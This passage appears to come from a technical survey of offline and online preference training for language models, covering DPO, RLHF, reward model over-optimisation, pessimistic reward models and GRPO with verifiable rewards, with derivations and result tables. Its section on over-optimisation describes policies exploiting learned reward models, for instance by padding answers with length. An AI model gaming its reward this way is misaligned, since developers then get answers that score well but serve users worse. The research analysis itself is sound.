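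Here $p(v)$ is the model's current probability for $v$ as the next token, $p_{\text{ref}}(v)$ is the reference model's probability for it, and $\lambda$ sets how far ahead to forecast. Suppose only two tokens are possible, each with a probability of 0.5 before training, and the wrong token's probability has since fallen to 0.4. With $\lambda = 2$, the forecast for the wrong token is about 0.23, so the penalty on it eases sooner. The forecast for the right token is 0.77, above its current 0.6, so its weight increases.

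The forecasts were fairly accurate in the one run where the researchers checked them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model after 5,000 training steps and the same model after 20,000 was 12.69, but the divergence between the forecast with $\lambda = 2$ and the 20,000-step model was only 0.67.

For the main experiments, each model wrote eight solutions to each of about 12,000 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A program marked the final answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

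| Model | Before | Right answers only (SFT) | DPO | Offline policy gradient | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8% | 40.8% | 47.9% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6% | 45.7% | 45.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6% | 29.0% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |

Using the wrong answers clearly helped Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on the right answers alone added two points, while every method that also used the wrong ones added at least six. No method gained much on the Llama model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the 13-point gain may not be typical. That gain also came from the best of three runs with different random seeds. The three runs averaged 50.9%, compared with 47.0% for DPO and 46.7% for the plain policy gradient. On programming problems, FPA beat the plain policy gradient by less than a point with the same Qwen model.

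Further runs on Qwen3-4B-Base tested the explanation. Halving the penalty on every wrong answer gave 45.1%, slightly worse than the full penalty, so a weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. Using forecasts only for wrong answers gave 47.9%. Using them only for right answers gave just 18.6%, because the right answers were losing probability and the forecasts of further losses reduced their weights even more. In a longer run, the plain policy gradient's accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps, while FPA's stayed fairly stable.

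Someone with only the file would have had trouble reproducing these results. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, DPO reached 47.9%. At twice that rate it reached 34.6%, which is worse than no training, and the plain policy gradient also fell below its starting point. Although the training was offline, Oh and colleagues used new checks to choose $\lambda$ and when to stop. They measured accuracy on held-out problems by having the trained models write new answers and marking them against the key.

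They also compared FPA with two online methods, GRPO and DAPO, which keep generating new answers during training and score them with a rule. On two H200 graphics processors, FPA reached 73% on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, after about three hours, including an hour to generate the file. DAPO took about 17 hours to reach a similar level. Offline training also saves time on later experiments because developers can reuse the file.

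The comparison covers only one 4-billion-parameter model. It measures the time to reach a given accuracy, so it doesn't show which method would end up better with more time. The paper reports a search over learning rates for DPO and the plain policy gradient, but lists only one rate for the online methods, a fifth of the rate FPA used. A larger rate might have narrowed the gap or made the online methods unstable.

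### Files that the model wrote itself

In PCL-Reasoner and the main FPA experiments, the model being trained had written the answers itself, an advantage that most logs lack. The behaviour policy and the starting policy were the same, apart from small differences in how the software sampled answers, so the concentrability coefficient was close to 1 when training began. If the model uses an approach 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight samples contains it, but the chance falls to 8% for an approach it uses 1% of the time. This is one reason to expect training on such logs to refine what the model can already do instead of teaching it something new.

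Oh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Math-Step-DPO-10K, a public preference dataset whose answers the model had not written. FPA reached 47.3% with this dataset, compared with 51.8% with the model's own answers, and DPO reached 44.2%, compared with 47.9%. The public dataset also used different problems and scored individual steps, so coverage may explain only part of the gap.

Even a file of the model's own answers goes out of date as the model changes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with four methods, all on the same fixed pool of answers. Their own method, GGPO, starts from the second step of the DPO derivation. If the model has reached the best policy, then

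$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. GGPO computes this quantity for a group of answers and adjusts the model to make the values equal. It needs no importance weights.

GGPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 33.0% to 59.8% in 240 updates, after which accuracy declined. Two of the other methods also peaked at 240 updates. The fourth, GRPO without importance correction, stayed close to the pool. By update 160, the effective sample size for GGPO was below a thousandth of the answers in each block of 2,048, or about two answers, but accuracy kept rising for another 80 updates. Weights on whole answers evidently underestimate how much a language model can still learn, since it can generalise from one solution to others that share its steps. The weights still indicated that the file was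 running out of useful data, whereas the researchers could locate the peak only by scoring new answers.

### Importance weights for preference pairs

Nguyen and colleagues put importance weights into the DPO loss. They multiply the loss for each pair by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)},\; M\right)$$

where $M$ is the clipping limit. Without clipping, and with full support, the weighted loss equals on average the loss on fresh pairs from the new model.

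In practice, the weighting mainly serves to stop training early. If both answers in a pair fall to a tenth of their original probability, the weight is 1/100 and the pair hardly affects the model. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version improved or stayed level. This is useful when nobody can run new checks, because training slows down without anyone measuring accuracy.

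On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 preferred the weighted model's answers to those in the file 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, the weighted model scored 6.3%, ordinary DPO 5.8% and a rival method 6.9%. The conversations date from 2022, before the Llama 3.2 model used in the experiment existed, so the reference model did not generate them. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities therefore doesn't give true importance weights for that file, though it can still slow the training.

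### Learning from text that another system wrote

A company's old messages are a harder case. The old system may have written each message only once, so whole-message weights are useless, and the new model may write quite differently. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, handle this by learning about types of message. Their method, PolicyLift, has three stages:

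1. A neural network sorts the logged messages into a small number of types. Training favours types that help to predict the outcome, occur about equally often, and appear with all kinds of customer.
2. A second model predicts the outcome of each type for each customer. The method picks the best type, but only among those that the old system would use for that customer with at least some minimum probability.
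3. To answer a new customer, the method asks the old system for messages until it produces one of the chosen type.

Suppose the help desk's old chatbot gives step-by-step instructions 20% of the time and sends a link the rest of the time. It solves 70% of problems when it gives instructions and 45% when it sends a link, which is 50% overall. If the customers who got instructions were similar to those who got links, always giving instructions would solve 70%. PolicyLift would need five drafts on average to get one with instructions.

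The third stage makes the 70% trustworthy because it draws the instructions from the old chatbot, which keeps the mix of instructions the same as in the log. If another model wrote them, they might be better or worse than the chatbot's, and we couldn't tell which from the log. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that, when the mix stays the same, the value estimated for a choice of types carries over exactly to the messages sent, provided that there are no hidden confounders and the search for a matching draft has no limit. BCQ similarly chooses among actions sampled from a model of the log.

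PolicyLift raised the average score from 0.103 to 0.236 on a public benchmark in which a language model writes personalised film descriptions and a simulator trained on real users' responses scores them. Two methods that were also given the instruction that produced each description scored 0.227 and 0.268, and the second varied a lot between runs. On a set of generated news headlines, sorting the headlines into learned types gave a gain of 0.048, while sorting them at random gave 0.040, a difference within the margin of error. The learned types mattered far more for the film descriptions, where the gain was 0.133 with learned types and 0.012 with random ones.

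PolicyLift needs the old system to still be running, so it can't help when the messages came from staff who have left. It also doesn't pick the best message within a type. Because the old system writes every message, PolicyLift can make a rare but good type of message common, but it can't send anything the old system would never have written.

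## Scoring new answers with a model learned from the log

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to logged human preferences, then trains the language model on new answers that the reward model scores. This often works better than training on the log directly, which is surprising because no human reads the new answers.

### Why new answers shouldn't help

The argument that the detour is pointless has three steps:

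1. By the data processing inequality, neither the reward model nor the new answers it scores can add information about people's true preferences.
2. A language model can express the same preferences as a reward model. As in the derivation of DPO, every policy $\pi$ corresponds to a reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so DPO in effect fits a reward model that is also a policy.
3. Both methods find the best fit to the log.

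If all three steps hold, the two methods should produce the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove this under idealised conditions. Let the best-fitting reward be $\hat r = \beta \log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty of strength $\beta$, online training then looks for the policy

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

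which is the one DPO would have found without any new answers. The result holds for logs of any size and coverage. It assumes that policies and reward models can represent exactly the same preferences, and that every stage of training reaches its optimum.

The first step is hard to dispute. Knowledge from pretraining doesn't justify training a separate reward model either, since the policy can start from the same pretrained model. The last two steps are weaker, because a policy may have trouble learning a preference from a limited log even if it can represent it, and two policies that fit the log equally well can behave differently outside it.

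### An early controlled comparison

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured the advantage using a large preference model in place of human judges. This "golden" model relabelled four public datasets and later evaluated the trained policies. The offline policies learned from the relabelled pairs. The online policies generated new pairs, and a smaller preference model fitted to the same data labelled them. Both used IPO, a relative of DPO, so only the source of the answers differed.

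The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far training had moved them. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though they tried several settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. The difference was clearest for summaries and helpful conversations.

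They then saved every pair from an online run and used them for offline training. In the original order, this would repeat the online run. In random order, the same pairs improved little on ordinary offline training for most of the datasets, though on conversations from Chatbot Arena they nearly closed the gap with online training. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm. So having the right answers in the file was usually not enough, and it also mattered whether the model was trained on them at about the time it would have written them itself.

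Offline training improved only slightly on the starting model when both answers in each pair came from the final online policy, even though those answers were far better than what the starting model could write. Training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

### Keeping the model near its starting point

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, attribute part of the gap to what happens to answers outside the log. Suppose the help desk's starting model sends replies A and B equally often and never sends C. DPO trains only on comparisons between A and B, so its loss depends only on their relative probabilities. The two policies below have the same loss.

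| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Second policy | 0.2% | 0.8% | 99% |

DPO can fail even when the absolute rewards it implies for A and B are almost right. If both are too low by 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, the two replies have $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the probability they should have. The other 10% goes to C, so about one in ten customers gets an untested reply. The starting model never sends C, so the KL divergence is infinite, and the objective, reward minus the KL penalty, is minus infinity.

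Online training can measure the KL divergence on the answers the model currently writes. An answer like C then incurs the penalty as soon as it appears, even though nobody has scored it. Song and colleagues show that this keeps the policy within a fixed distance of the starting model. The starting model has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so the trained policy can be better on the objective only if its extra reward exceeds its penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the extra reward is at most $2R$, and therefore

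$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The two guarantees differ only in the coverage they need:

$$\text{DPO: } O\!\left(C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \text{RLHF: } O\!\left(C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

These bounds limit how far the objective can fall short of its best possible value. Here $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the starting model's answers. $C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest concentrability coefficient of any policy, with the starting model as the source of the log, and $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest among policies within the KL limit. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs the stronger condition.

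The weaker condition can still be hard to meet. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, even the exact solution may give an answer up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as often as the starting model did. The proof also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded. Developers commonly bound them by clipping or rescaling, but the rewards implied by DPO have no natural limit.

If the penalty matters, new answers should help even without scores. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which trains on the logged pairs with DPO and uses new, unscored answers only to compute the KL penalty. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

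| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rate was still lower than those published for full online training with a reward model, so the penalty accounts for some of online training's advantage but probably not all of it.

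DPO and IPO already include a penalty of sorts, but Nguyen and colleagues show why it fails on old answers. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. Near the start of training, the loss contains a term proportional to $\rho^2$. If the pairs come from the current model, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\right] \propto \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

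so reducing this term also pulls the model back towards its starting point. With logged pairs, the equality breaks down as the model changes, and an extra term lowers the probability of both logged answers. In a small example with four actions, the two gradients agreed closely when $\beta$ was large but could point in opposing directions when it was small. This may also be why the shuffled pairs did so poorly. When Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that only clones the preferred answer, and so has no built-in penalty to go wrong, the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training.

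### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues doubt that the penalty fully explains why online training does better. In their main experiments, also on summaries of Reddit posts, they used DPO for both offline and online training. For online training, the model generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The offline and online runs had the same starting model, logged preferences, settings and number of training steps. Online training still did clearly better. It even improved a model that had already finished DPO on the same log, without any further human labels.

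They then tested several possible causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A better penalty | Use the same form of penalty in both methods | The gap remained |
| Easier optimisation | Score new answers to nearly three times as many prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use a log of answers from the starting model alone | Online training still improved the DPO model |
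| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Also test them on familiar ones | They were better there too |

The first test is less decisive than it looks, because the same penalty can work differently on fresh and old answers, and Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. The last test is more revealing because it compares two kinds of reward model that started from the same model and learned from the same preferences. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer one score, while a policy used as a reward model builds that score from a separate number for each token, which makes it closer to a Q-function. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better.

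Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer often takes a simpler rule than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can judge routes once it has learned that good ones reach the exit without crossing walls, and a few examples may teach it that. But a policy that produces routes from any starting point must know the right direction in every square.

Suppose there are a thousand simple rules for judging help-desk replies and a billion possible policies. A developer who first picks the rule that best fits the log, and then finds the best policy for that rule, chooses among at most a thousand policies. DPO searches all billion, and many of them may fit a short log well by chance. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the two-stage method gives the same policy as fitting the log directly with the choice limited to policies that are optimal for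 some simple rule. Nobody knows how to impose that limit on DPO directly.

This is compatible with the information argument because the log doesn't supply the assumption that narrows the search, which is that simple judging rules are more likely to be right. This assumption works like the earlier limit on how fast success rates can change between similar replies, and it can be wrong. Developers may be making it without noticing, since neural networks seem to favour simple functions by default.

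If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, writing should be about as easy as judging. Online training raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- **Matching a reference.** They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score for how much of a person's summary reappears in the model's, in the same order. A perfect judge would have to know the person's summary for every post, and a writer who knew it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, while another pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

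The result of the two-word test fits both this explanation and the one based on coverage, since a log covers two-word answers far better than long ones. The ROUGE-L test is better evidence, because the summaries kept their normal length. The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with enough data. But the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points when the researchers varied the size of the log, so either the full dataset was much too small or something else contributes to the gap.

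### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is useful only while its scores track the true reward. If training optimises those scores hard enough, the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" scores and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller models' scores.

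They used two kinds of optimisation. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, which gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The alternative was reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

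In both formulas, the true reward rises, peaks and then falls. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true reward under best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and is back to its starting value at $d = 5$. The reward model's score kept rising after the true reward had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

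Noise alone would not make the true reward fall. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has a true reward only 1 point above average, on average, because of the same winner's curse that affects choosing among policies. A higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the log, the reward model may learn to score length highly, and the policy will keep adding text long after it has stopped helping.

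Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so a limit that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for the other.

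DPO and similar methods, which skip the separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also described these methods.

### How much optimisation a log can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a deliberately simple model. Every possible answer has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers suitable. A log of $M$ comparisons then limits the average gain over the starting model to

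$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed. This holds for any method of using the log.

The part that depends on $M$ comes from the number of different answers in the comparisons, which is at most $2M$. Because rewards are independent, the log gives no information about any other answer, as with reply C. The best possible choice is therefore the top logged answer that suits the prompt, and the highest of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

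If every answer suits every prompt, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only 37%, from about $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. The formula also suggests how far to let the policy move, and in this example the KL limit should increase from about 7 to about 13. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one only allows more over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by treating the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and using learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose answers. For each log size $M$, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest learned model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Growth was still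 slow when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

The square root is less certain. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the same model, and it fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. With exact labels, the square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models. The formula's success is also a little surprising, because the test prompts were new and the reward models had to generalise from logged answers to unlogged ones, which is impossible in the theory. All the experiments used a model's preferences in place of people's.

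### Over-optimisation and extrapolation error

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) identifies extrapolation error on unfamiliar answers as a primary cause of over-optimisation. Q-learning fails in much the same way. In both cases, a learned function is wrong about actions missing from the log, and training pushes the policy toward the actions it overrates. More of them appear as the policy changes. Tang and colleagues observed this directly when their learned preference model became less accurate on the online policy's answers as training went on.

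The errors spread differently, though. In Q-learning, an inflated value becomes part of the target for the step before, so the value estimates get worse during training. A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy learns, and it scores a finished answer without using its own estimate of a later state, so its errors don't feed back into it. Q-values can diverge even if the policy never runs, whereas over-optimisation shows up in the answers the policy writes.

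The developer can read the new answers and could stop training if every reply had doubled in length, but reading the replies and deciding that they are worse is already a new check. The developer can test the reward model on held-out comparisons from the log without a new check. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out error hold up about equally well under optimisation, so this test may help in choosing between them, but it doesn't show when to stop training.

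### Making the reward model pessimistic

A KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism because it depends on how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether the reward model is wrong there. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that KL-based methods can therefore be too lenient with some policies and too strict with others that are far from the data. It instead trains the reward model to give the policy's answers low scores while training the policy to get high ones. The aim is a reward model pessimistic enough that a policy can maximise its score without any penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* restricts the policy more. It tries to keep the policy within the region that the reward model's training data cover, since a single unsupported token can make the score of everything after it unreliable.

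Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, build the caution into the fitting of the reward model. Leaving out their corrections for bad labels and long answers, they choose the reward $r$ that minimises

$$L(r) + \eta \max_\pi \left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}$$

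where $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ fits the logged preferences, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ represents the answers in the log, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. The second term is large when some policy could score much better than the logged answers. At the help desk, no logged comparison involves C, so its score doesn't affect $L(r)$. If the starting model might send C, the second term pushes that score down.

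Solving the inner maximisation shows how close this is to CQL. The second term becomes

$$\eta\left(\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]\right)$$

averaged over prompts. Like CQL's penalty, it lowers the highest values and raises those of logged actions. If the policy itself defines the reward, as in DPO, the logarithm vanishes and what remains, apart from a constant, is

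$$-\,\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is behavioural cloning of the baseline answers. A developer can therefore get this kind of pessimism by adding a cloning term to DPO, which also makes it harder for probability to shift from the logged answers to unscored ones.

Chen and colleagues prove that the error rates of their full method match the best known rates for simpler problems with clean labels. But a developer still has to choose $\eta$, just like the KL limit or the number of answers in best-of-$n$. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could locate the peak because they had a model that gave the true score of any new answer. A developer who has only the log must choose these settings without seeing where the peak is.

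## Scoring new answers with a rule: what fresh checks change

A program that checks each new answer against a key or a set of tests can add information about the true reward, which a reward model learned from the log can't do. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a language model on the program's scores, so the model can get feedback on whether an answer is right even if nobody has seen that answer before.

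### The loop

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to a problem, often eight.
2. The checker scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group, which gives the answer's *advantage*.
4. An update makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.
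5. The updated model writes the next group.

The best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which dates from 2024. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are right, the figures are 0.38 and −2.65. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have a large effect.

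For token $t$ of answer $i$, GRPO then computes

$$g_{i,t} = \min\{\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i\}$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ after clipping to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. It averages $g_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group, and it changes the model to raise that average. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance weight of a single token, which is its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the copy that wrote the answer. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a right answer stops affecting the update once it has become 20% more likely, and a token in a wrong answer stops once it has become 20% less likely.

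Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the correct steps in a wrong solution lose probability along with the mistake. Training on a fixed file of scored answers has the same problem, and nothing in the file corrects it. When the checker scores new answers during training, a model that stops writing a step it needs will soon fail more often, and the few answers that still contain the step will get large positive advantages. If probability shifts to answers that nobody has scored, the model starts writing them and the checker scores them.

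### One hundred trials of reply C

The help desk can do the same thing by hand. The log can't narrow the range of possible success rates for reply C, but sending that reply to 100 customers would give an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.05.

If C solves only 10% of problems, trying it on 100 customers will leave about 70 more problems unsolved than sending them B would have. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem, by contrast, harms nobody, so a developer can run millions of checks and pay only for the computing.

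A hundred trials are enough for one reply to one kind of question, but a language model has far too many possible answers to test each one, so it still has to generalise. Whereas a fixed log covers the answers that the old policy favoured, the loop tests those that the model currently favours, where an overestimate would do the most harm.

### How much new answers add

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much the loop adds by changing how often the model wrote new answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on answers that were either written before training began or renewed every 1, 5, 10 or 100 updates. They also ran GRPO with new answers at every update.

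The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection. The researchers removed proofs, which answer matching can't check, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. For DPO, they paired a random right answer with a random wrong one. The other task was following open-ended instructions that people had typed into a chatbot. For DPO on this task, they paired the answers that a reward model scored best and worst in each group.

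The table gives accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and scores on two tests of instruction-following, in which GPT-4 models act as judges.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
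| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline training gained 6.3 points and online DPO gained 11.3, so training on fixed answers achieved more than half of the online improvement. The gap between offline and online training is clearest on the NuminaMath test, where it is about four times its standard error. The runs with new answers mostly differ too little to rank. Generating new answers every 100 updates worked as well as generating them constantly for mathematics, but the researchers found that interval too unstable for instruction following with the settings they used.

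The mathematics runs don't show how much of the gain came from the new checks, because renewing the answers changed both what the model trained on and what the checker measured. To separate these effects, researchers would have to score the new mathematics answers with a model learned from the first batch of scores. The instruction results show that new answers can help a great deal without any new measurement of what people want. However, the answers grew longer during training, which is the usual weakness of reward models. The researchers allowed for this by using a length-adjusted score to choose snapshots of the model.

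### Why each refresh makes the next one more useful

Suppose a model uses a promising method in 1% of its answers, and the method works half the time. A thousand checked answers contain about ten uses of the method, so the standard error of its success rate is 0.16. If training on those answers raises the method's share to 20%, the next thousand contain about 200 uses, and the standard error over both batches falls to 0.03. If the starting model had written the second thousand as well, there would be only about 20 uses in all, and the standard error would be 0.11.

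Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the model's parameters and those of the best policy after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage coefficient of any model within distance $r$ of the best one. With $n$ new comparisons per round, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

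$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

If $n$ is large enough, the first round brings the model closer to the best policy. The updated model has better coverage, so the same number of comparisons reduces the error further in the next round. An offline learner keeps the coverage it started with.

Write $R$ for the largest possible starting distance and $\varepsilon$ for the accuracy required. The total numbers of comparisons are then about

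$$\text{offline: } \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{with new answers: } \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} + C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

Poor coverage multiplies the amount of data needed for a given accuracy offline, but with new answers it adds a separate amount that hardly grows as the accuracy requirement gets stricter. In the worst case, any method that learns from the starting model's answers needs at least the offline amount. But $C(R)$ appears in both expressions, so a starting model that almost never produces a good answer requires a large first batch either way.

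The proof covers DPO with preference pairs, for models whose log-probabilities are linear in known features. It doesn't cover GRPO with a rule, though its coverage argument seems likely to carry over. The proof also assumes that whoever labels the new pairs uses the true preferences. If a reward model labels them, the policy converges on the reward model's preferences.

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction using reward models as labellers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 before training. Three offline passes over a fixed set of pairs raised this to 41.3%, while three rounds with new pairs gave 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. The new pairs gave an advantage only from the second round, after the model had written new answers.

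The theory also suggests that a few refreshes may be enough. In one version of the method, half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution chosen to cover the features as evenly as possible. Two rounds are then enough, however poor the starting model's coverage is. Computing that distribution requires considering every possible answer, which is realistic for a list of prepared replies but not for free text.

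### How old the checked answers can be

Developers would like to refresh less often because each refresh takes time. One program writes answers quickly and another trains the model, so every refresh means copying the new model from the second program to the first, and processors may stand idle meanwhile. These delays now affect a large part of the processor time used to train a model. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the processor time spent on reinforcement learning with that spent on pretraining. The ratio was about 5% for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and more than 170% for Beam, a model from October 2026 whose training used over 100 million rollouts.

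*Staleness* is the number of updates made on one batch of rollouts before the model writes another. Tian and colleagues call it $\mu$. They compare standard GRPO at $\mu = 4$ with their own method, µ-GRPO, at $\mu = 1{,}024$. Each run had 4,096 updates, so standard GRPO needed 1,024 batches and µ-GRPO needed four. Both used the same number of checked answers, so the comparison is about the age of the checks. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with training time in brackets.

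| Model | GRPO, $\mu = 4$ | GRPO, $\mu = 1{,}024$ | µ-GRPO, $\mu = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% (22.7 h) | 18.3% (19.3 h) | 22.9% (18.6 h) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% (23.7 h) | 41.8% (17.9 h) | 48.0% (18.1 h) |
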